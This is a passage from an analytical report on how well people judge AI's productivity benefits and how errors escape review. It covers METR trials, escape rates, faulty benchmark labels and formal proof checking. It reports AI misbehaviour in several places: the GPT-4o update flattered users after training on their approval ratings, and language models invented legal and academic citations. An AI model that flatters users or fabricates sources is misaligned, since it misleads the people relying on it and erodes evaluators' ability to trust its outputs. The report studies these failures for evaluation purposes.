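The ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. If they overestimate its help, they may spend too much time on the tasks they give to AI, and the gain in value could be lower than any of these calculated gains.

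A gap between perceived and measured benefit shows misjudgement only if the user and the researcher mean the same thing by "benefit". A user who reports a threefold gain may be thinking of the tasks they do now, while a researcher times the tasks people did before they had AI. METR's first trial mostly avoided this problem, because developers chose their tasks before each one was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and then estimated how AI affected the time those tasks took.

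### When nobody wants to work without AI

People's reports of how much AI helps them are unreliable if they differ from the measured benefit, but measuring that benefit requires a comparison with similar work done without AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, writes that developers now prefer AI so strongly that researchers can no longer run a randomised trial of its effect. The median respondent to the METR survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month.

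The comparison between working with and without AI also changes as people come to depend on it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The decline may be a brief effect of losing the tool rather than a lasting loss of skill, but either would distort a trial that takes AI away from regular users.

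Suppose a task took 100 minutes before people had AI and takes 80 with it, a saving of 20%. If regular users now need 110 minutes to do it without AI, a trial will measure a saving of 27%, even though the AI has not improved. In a reply that Willison reproduced, one of the researchers from METR's first trial raised the same problem and said it was hard to know the right baseline.

The baseline against which users judge AI's benefit may also shift. System administrators interviewed for *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) had begun to judge even their manual work by the speed they were used to with AI. An ordinary pace without AI might therefore feel slow to them, which would make AI's benefit seem larger.

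METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) let all participants use AI but randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Recruiting people should be easier when nobody has to give up AI, but the result measures the improvement from one model to the next rather than the benefit of using AI at all.

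Other studies compare companies that adopted AI at different times, which only works while some companies have not yet adopted it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 718 firms and found that AI tools raised coding productivity but software output did not rise as much, partly because AI agents' work took longer to review. Programmers could therefore be right about their own speed and still overestimate what their employer gained.

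*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

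Kwa made a simpler calculation from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If code output rises by a factor M and researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, a standard economic formula puts the increase in their total output at

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, this is 2.83. Kwa estimates about 2.5, because some of the extra code may be wordier or barely useful. In Anthropic's March 2026 survey, the median employee reported a fourfold gain in output. The difference looks like another gap between perception and measurement, but Kwa assumed that AI sped up only coding, and some at METR disagree with the estimate.

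Estimates based on records of people's work with AI can also overstate the benefit. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate that AI sped up the tasks they gave it by a factor of 1.5 to 13. It treats this range as a loose upper limit on the real gain, since people choose to use AI where it helps most.

A company that wants to know how far to trust its users' reports should therefore compare those reports with measured results before users depend on a tool. It could randomly choose which employees get the tool first, have everyone record their time on tasks they selected in advance, and ask those with the tool how much time they think it saved. Separate questions about time, effort and value would help show whether people had misjudged their speed or were reporting a different benefit. Employees still waiting for the tool have nothing to give up, so they have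 less reason to refuse to take part or to withhold tasks.

The comparison is expensive, though. The developers in METR's first trial worked for roughly 490 hours, which comes to about $74,000 at $150 an hour, and the confidence interval was still 37 percentage points wide. The comparison also measures only whether people can judge how useful an AI is. Three-quarters of those developers said they read every line of code the AI wrote, and overall they rejected most of its suggestions, so they may have been good at judging its code even though they were wrong about the time it saved.

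## Errors found only after release

Someone can misjudge how much time an AI saves and still judge its outputs well. The errors that evaluators approve stay in the product until somebody else finds them. Software engineers summarise these late discoveries as an escape rate:

escape rate = errors found after release / all errors found so far

The escape rate is the share of all errors, including those evaluators caught before release, that are found only after release. A company can calculate it from its own records, without planting errors or specially checking a sample of outputs. But it has to wait for users to find the errors, which may take days or years.

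### Why the escape rate starts too low

If people eventually found every error, the escape rate would equal the false acceptance rate, 1−d. In the running example, it would be 20% for the older model (6 of 30 errors) and 60% for the newer one (9 of 15).

Suppose a company releases 1,000 of the newer model's outputs every month from January to April. Each batch contains 150 errors. Evaluators catch 60 and miss 90. Users then find a third of the remaining errors each month.

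| Release | Caught before release | Found in January | February | March | April | Escape rate at the end of April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 9 | 55% |
| February | 60 | – | 30 | 20 | 13 | 51% |
| March | 60 | – | – | 30 | 20 | 45% |
| April | 60 | – | – | – | 30 | 33% |

Evaluators caught 40% of errors each time, though they seem to improve every month in the last column. The April release looks best only because users have had just one month to find its errors.

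The company should compare releases at the same age. Every release in the table has an escape rate of 33% after one month, so the rate has not changed. The company can also use older releases to predict the final figure for newer ones, as insurers do with claims that customers have not yet made. By the end of April, users had found 2.4 times as many errors in the January release as they had in its first month (72 compared with 30). If the April release follows the same pattern, its count will also rise from 30 to 72.

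This prediction fails if errors become subtler, because users will take longer to find them. If users found only a tenth of the newer model's remaining errors each month, its escape rate after one month would be 13%. That is lower than the older model's final figure of 20%, even though evaluators miss three times as large a share of its errors.

The escape rate, the share of known errors found only after release, leaves out errors that nobody ever finds. Comparing two reviewers' findings before release can give an estimate of how many errors they missed, but it also leaves out errors that nobody can recognise. The escape rate is therefore most misleading when an output's users know no more than its evaluators did.

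### The GPT-4o update

The sycophancy in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o was discovered unusually quickly. OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. One reason three days were enough, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

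The standard tests before release covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but not sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly measured harm by malicious users, so a sycophantic answer to an ordinary user would have passed both sets of tests.

The trial with a small number of users had a different weakness. The update had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and the trial also counted these ratings, along with direct comparisons and usage patterns. The model did well in the trial, but because it had been trained to earn users' approval, the trial was a poor check on whether it deserved that approval.

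The expert testers who felt that something was off came closest to identifying the problem, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI later said it was wrong to release the update anyway, and committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when the quantitative results look good.

Some evaluators noticed a symptom of the problem, but the company gave more weight to an average rating. Keeping a record of evaluators' doubts, including those that managers overruled, would show how often such doubts turn out to be right.

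The escape rate is also a poor measure of how serious this case was. The update would count as one error, the same as a typo in a help page, although the fault could affect millions of conversations. A company should at least report serious errors separately and estimate how many people each one reached.

### Benchmark answers that people had approved

Faults in benchmarks can take much longer to find because developers see only a score and may mistake a low one for a weakness in the model. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks that engineers had reviewed for fairness, came out in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) appeared 18 months later.

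For that audit, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the task description. The other seven had various faults.

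One task required adding support for Python's type hints to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the description, so a programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail. The three original reviewers could easily have missed this, because the description makes sense and the official solution passes the tests. The fault becomes obvious when somebody submits a different correct solution.

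OpenAI audited only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The rate for the whole benchmark is at least 16.4%, which assumes that the other 362 tasks have no faults.

Faults like these become easier to notice as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the remaining failures. Suppose a model fails all 82 faulty tasks. If it also fails half of the other 418, the faulty tasks account for 28% of its failures. If it scores 80.9% overall, the best result when OpenAI wrote its audit, they account for 86%. OpenAI began looking for faults after progress had slowed to six points in six months.

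Models can pass faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning referred to release notes that mention a setting that the tests required but the task description omitted. Models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training, which made the faults harder to detect.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and engineers judged 249 broken. The best models were already passing 80.3% of all tasks. If 30% were broken, such a model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Engineers named overly lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

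Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, and told its reviewers that they did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. About six months after the benchmark's release in January 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse checked its chemistry and biology questions against published literature and found that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues put expert disagreement at 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health.

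Those figures measure different things, because an expert may disagree with a defensible answer. In *HLE-Verified*, a larger check, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 668 questions needed no change. They revised 1,143, some only in the explanation, and could not settle the other 689. One official answer, about a complete paralysis of the nerve that moves the eye, placed the cause in the wrong part of the brainstem.

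Their results allow a rough estimate of how many questions had faults that affected scores. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.04 points on text-only questions with a revised problem or answer, and by 9.95 points on all text-only questions. If nothing else changed, the revised questions made up 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, of the text-only questions. The figure is the same for five of the seven models with published results, and 24% and 29% for the other two.

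The models scored 8% to 20% on these questions before the corrections and 43% to 52% afterwards, so the benchmark had often marked correct answers wrong. Some of the gain may be artificial, because AI models helped propose the corrections. Experts made the final decisions, but they may sometimes have accepted a mistake that several models shared.

The way the organisers selected questions also increased the share of wrong answers. They kept only questions that leading models got wrong, and a model that answers correctly still appears to fail if the official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models fail 30% of the others. If all the questions with wrong answers pass the filter, they make up about 15% of those that remain:

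0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 0.149

If a benchmark keeps only the questions that models fail, the share of wrong answers among contributors' submissions could triple before reviewers see them, even if nobody has become worse at reviewing. Such a benchmark needs more careful review than an ordinary exam.

### Invented citations

Language models sometimes cite court cases or papers that don't exist. Anyone can catch these errors by looking up the references, so when one is found only after release, it usually means that nobody checked.

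In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and on 1 March 2023 his firm filed a document citing six invented cases. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find some of them. They discovered the problem quickly because they had a strong reason to check. In June the judge fined the firm and two of its lawyers $5,000. By November 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases of invented material in court filings.

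Peer reviewers have less reason to look up every reference. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, reported at least 100 invented citations in about 50 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted the previous September. It had scanned more than 4,800 papers, so about 1% contained invented citations. The organisers replied that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's research. That is true, but an invented reference does show that neither the authors nor the reviewers checked it.

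Neither count gives the escape rate, the share of errors that get past checking, because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers and authors removed before submission. The database can grow because more lawyers use AI, more of them skip the check, or judges look more carefully.

### Using strong models to find faulty labels

Evaluators don't have to wait for users to find errors if a strong model can indicate which human verdicts to recheck. The two programming audits used this idea, and Zhai and colleagues took failure by several strong models as a sign that experts might need to re-examine a question. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which presents an automated auditor for benchmarks, cites a similar audit of mathematics problems that led to manual corrections. But OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 had not solved consistently, and OpenAI's account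 of the SWE-Bench Pro audit doesn't separate the tasks that models solved from those they failed, so neither audit can show how much more common faults were in failed tasks than in solved ones.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. Each pair consists of an experiment from a published machine learning paper and a version in which AI introduced one methodological flaw, typically by changing about 2% of the text. A model has to choose the sounder design, and the original is labeled as the correct answer.

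People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs. They first chose a design without knowing which was the original, then read a description of the flaw and judged whether it was real and serious. The table groups the pairs by how many of three strong models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose the original whichever design came first. The last column applies the reviewers' verdicts to the whole benchmark.

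| Models that chose the original | Pairs in the benchmark | Pairs reviewed | Judged valid | Estimated pairs not valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 79 | 66% | 99 |
| One | 229 | 43 | 74% | 59 |
| Two | 376 | 47 | 94% | 24 |
| Three | 963 | 41 | 93% | 70 |

Checking the 290 pairs that all three models failed would uncover about 99 doubtful labels, compared with about 39 in a random sample of the same size. This check can be done as soon as the labels are finished, before any user complains.

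Reviewing only the pairs that all three models got wrong would miss about 60% of the doubtful labels. More than a quarter of the doubtful labels are on pairs that all three models got right, though this estimate is uncertain because it depends on only three of the 41 pairs reviewed. Zhai and colleagues are right not to treat agreement among models as proof that an answer is correct.

Rejection by strong models is not enough reason to reverse a label. Two-thirds of the labels that all three models rejected were valid, so automatic reversal would introduce more errors than it removed. Of the 44 pairs that reviewers did not accept, they called 27 ambiguous and 17 invalid, often because the altered design was a reasonable alternative.

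The reviewers' verdicts are open to doubt, partly because each pair had only one reviewer. In the first stage, reviewers preferred the flawed design in 73 reviews, but in 46 of these the reviewer called the flaw real and serious after reading a description of it. These reviewers may have recognised a flaw they had missed, or they may have deferred to the description. If they deferred, more labels are doubtful than the table shows.

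AI models also made these labels, so we can only infer that the result applies to labels made by people. The inference is reasonable because a wrong label tends to conflict with a capable model's answer, whoever made the label. A company could test it by having experts re-examine two random samples of its evaluators' verdicts, one where strong models disagreed with the evaluators and one where they agreed. The experts should not know which sample a verdict came from.

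### Errors in work that people wrote and reviewed

The main objection to using late errors as a sign of failing evaluation is that errors have always escaped human review. A list of embarrassing cases can't show that review has become worse without a baseline. The baseline could be how often similar errors escaped before, or how often they still escape in work people produce without AI.

Errors in mathematics can survive for a long time even among very capable reviewers. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, has a proof of about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Plus, a mathematics magazine, a problem with the proof announced in 1983 took nine years and another paper of over 1,000 pages to fix.

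In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete version of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. The company's staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. According to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, the most notable error was in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which they had to prove another way. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) calls it a key theorem in the classification and says that it is true even though the proof was wrong.

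These errors escaped peer review decades before language models existed, so a few errors in AI-written proofs would not show that mathematicians could no longer check proofs. The severity of the errors also matters, because counting a missing condition the same as a false theorem would make the classification look much less reliable than it was.

The classification is a poor numerical baseline, however, because it was exceptionally long and Lean checked every step, which no ordinary reader does. The 722 AI-written mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 have been tested very differently. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that about 45% came with Lean code and that three of the others had been retracted by 12 November because of a sign error. That is under 1% of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, but only after a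 few weeks. This figure doesn't show whether these papers are more or less accurate than the classification's.

Better checking tools also make escape rates harder to compare over time. If a company starts running a strong AI checker on outputs it has already released, it will find more errors and its escape rate will rise, even if its evaluators are as good as before. For a fair comparison, the company should run the same checker on older releases and on comparable human work, and account for how severe the errors are. The comparison will cover only errors the checker can find.

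### Evaluator failure, higher volume and skipped checks

Even a real increase in escaped errors can have causes other than weaker evaluators. If a company releases N outputs, of which a share p are wrong, and evaluators examine a share s of them, the number of errors that escape is

N × p × (1 − sd)

Here d is the detection rate on outputs that someone examined. In the running example, 6 errors escape per 100 outputs from the older model. Each of the three changes below raises that number to 18.

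| | Outputs | Share examined | Detection rate when examined | Errors that escape | Eventual escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100% | 80% | 6 | 20% |
| Higher volume | 300 | 100% | 80% | 18 | 20% |
| Skipped checks | 100 | 50% | 80% | 18 | 60% |
| Evaluator failure | 100 | 100% | 40% | 18 | 60% |

If errors increase only because there are more outputs, the escape rate (the share of errors found only after release) stays the same, for example at 20%, so a higher volume of work isn't mistaken for worse evaluation. But the rate can't distinguish evaluators who skip half the outputs from evaluators who examine everything but miss more than they used to. The first group needs to do the checks, while the second needs more time, information or skill.

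Invented citations mostly result from skipped checks, because looking up a court case takes little skill. The faulty answers in Humanity's Last Exam came partly from a rule that let reviewers skip long checks. SWE-bench Verified is better evidence that evaluators were unable to find the faults, since three engineers had reviewed every task for them. But the engineers who later found the faults were looking at tasks a strong model had failed, which gave them a reason to be suspicious. The original reviewers may have lacked that hint rather than the skill.

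A company can often find out why errors escaped review by using them in a planted-error test and requiring a full check of each output. It should give the test to other evaluators from the same group, because the original ones may have heard about the errors after release. If these evaluators catch most of the errors, the original evaluators probably skipped or rushed their check. If they miss the errors too, the usual review can't find them, and more review of the same kind won't help.
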